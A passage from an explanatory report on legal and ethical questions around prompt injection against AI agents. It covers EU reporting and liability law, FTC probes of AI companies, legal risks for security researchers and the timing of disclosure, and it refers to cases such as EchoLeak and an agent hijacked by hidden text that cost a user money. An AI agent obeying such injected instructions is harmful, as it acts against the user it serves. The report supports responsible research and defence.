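The Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of software and connected devices, although it exempts medical devices and many purely online services. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and give more details within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix being available. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines, except that the final report is due after a month. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11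 December 2027.

The 24-hour deadline applies only if there is reliable evidence of malicious use, so a demonstration by researchers, such as EchoLeak, wouldn't trigger it. The duty is also difficult to apply to prompt injection. If every new wording that fools a model counts as a separate vulnerability, a manufacturer might have to report constantly. If they all count as one vulnerability, it has no complete fix, so the 14-day period might never start.

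The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without the victim having to prove carelessness, and it explicitly includes software and AI. Several of its provisions matter for security:

- Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective.
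- A manufacturer's liability doesn't fall because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.
- Courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one.
- Manufacturers can generally escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

That last defence would be hard to use for prompt injection, which has been publicly known since 2022. But the victim would still need to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A developer might argue that nobody can expect an AI system to resist every attack.

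The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A patient injured by a hijacked medical assistant could claim under it, but a European customer who lost €900 could not. That customer would have to rely on payment law, under which banks refund unauthorised payments and customers usually bear at most €50, unless they were grossly negligent. The main dispute would then be whether sharing a password with an agent is gross negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

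### The FTC's inquiries

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies without a new AI law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed in mid-October that it was investigating both companies for possible breaches of consumer protection law. The investigation had begun in the summer, and the FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could lead it to change how it designs its models.

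The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A company can be liable even if criminals directly caused the harm. The FTC sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers stole customers' card details, and in 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that poor data security can be an unfair practice.

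This test could fit Dana's case quite well. She could hardly have avoided text she couldn't see, though the deployer would say she could have avoided using the agent. A company that advertised its agent as safe while its own tests showed frequent successful attacks could also face a claim of deception. But an investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and the reports don't say that this one focuses on prompt injection.

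### What researchers risk

Companies often learn about flaws from outside researchers, who usually follow coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the problem, often 90 days, and then publishes. Researchers also have a duty to avoid doing harm themselves. They should use their own accounts where possible, look at no more private data than they need to prove the flaw, and not demand money for keeping quiet. When they test indirect injections, they also have to make sure other people's assistants can't read the test, because an instruction on a public web page could affect strangers.

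Even careful security researchers may face lawsuits or criminal charges. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Logging in with a guessed password, as the researchers who examined McHire did, fits that description far better than typing a trick question into a public chatbot. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that doesn't prevent private lawsuits or charges under state law.

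AI companies can also close the accounts of people who break their terms of use, which often prohibit attempts to get around safeguards. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and others called on AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow agreed rules. They argued that fear of losing access discourages independent testing. Rules about reporting promptly and leaving other people's data alone would make it harder for attackers to claim to be researchers when caught, a concern companies might have.

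### Publishing before a fix exists

The main argument against publishing early is that attackers learn a method while users have no protection. The main argument for it is that attackers may already know the method, and publicity may be the only way to make a company act. Mindgard published its findings 39 days after first contacting Doctronic, while Aim Security waited until Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak.

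Whether publishing a flaw does less harm than keeping it secret depends on how much publication increases attacks and how much it speeds up the fix. Suppose a secret flaw harms two people a week and the company would take 20 weeks to fix it, so there would be 40 victims. If publication raises the harm to ten people a week but the company fixes the flaw in three weeks, there would be 30 victims. If the fix took five weeks, there would be 50, and publishing early would have been the wrong decision. A researcher rarely knows any of these numbers in advance, which is a good reason to start with a private report and a deadline.

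A rule against publishing a weakness before it is gone would keep users uninformed about prompt injection indefinitely, although they could protect themselves by withdrawing an agent's access to their email or bank account. Researchers can usually tell the public which product is affected, what access the attack needs and what it can do, without publishing the text that makes it work. This still gives attackers some help, since a skilled one may be able to work out the text. Withholding the text makes the finding harder for other researchers to check and easier for the company to dismiss, so an independent expert may need to see the full details in private.
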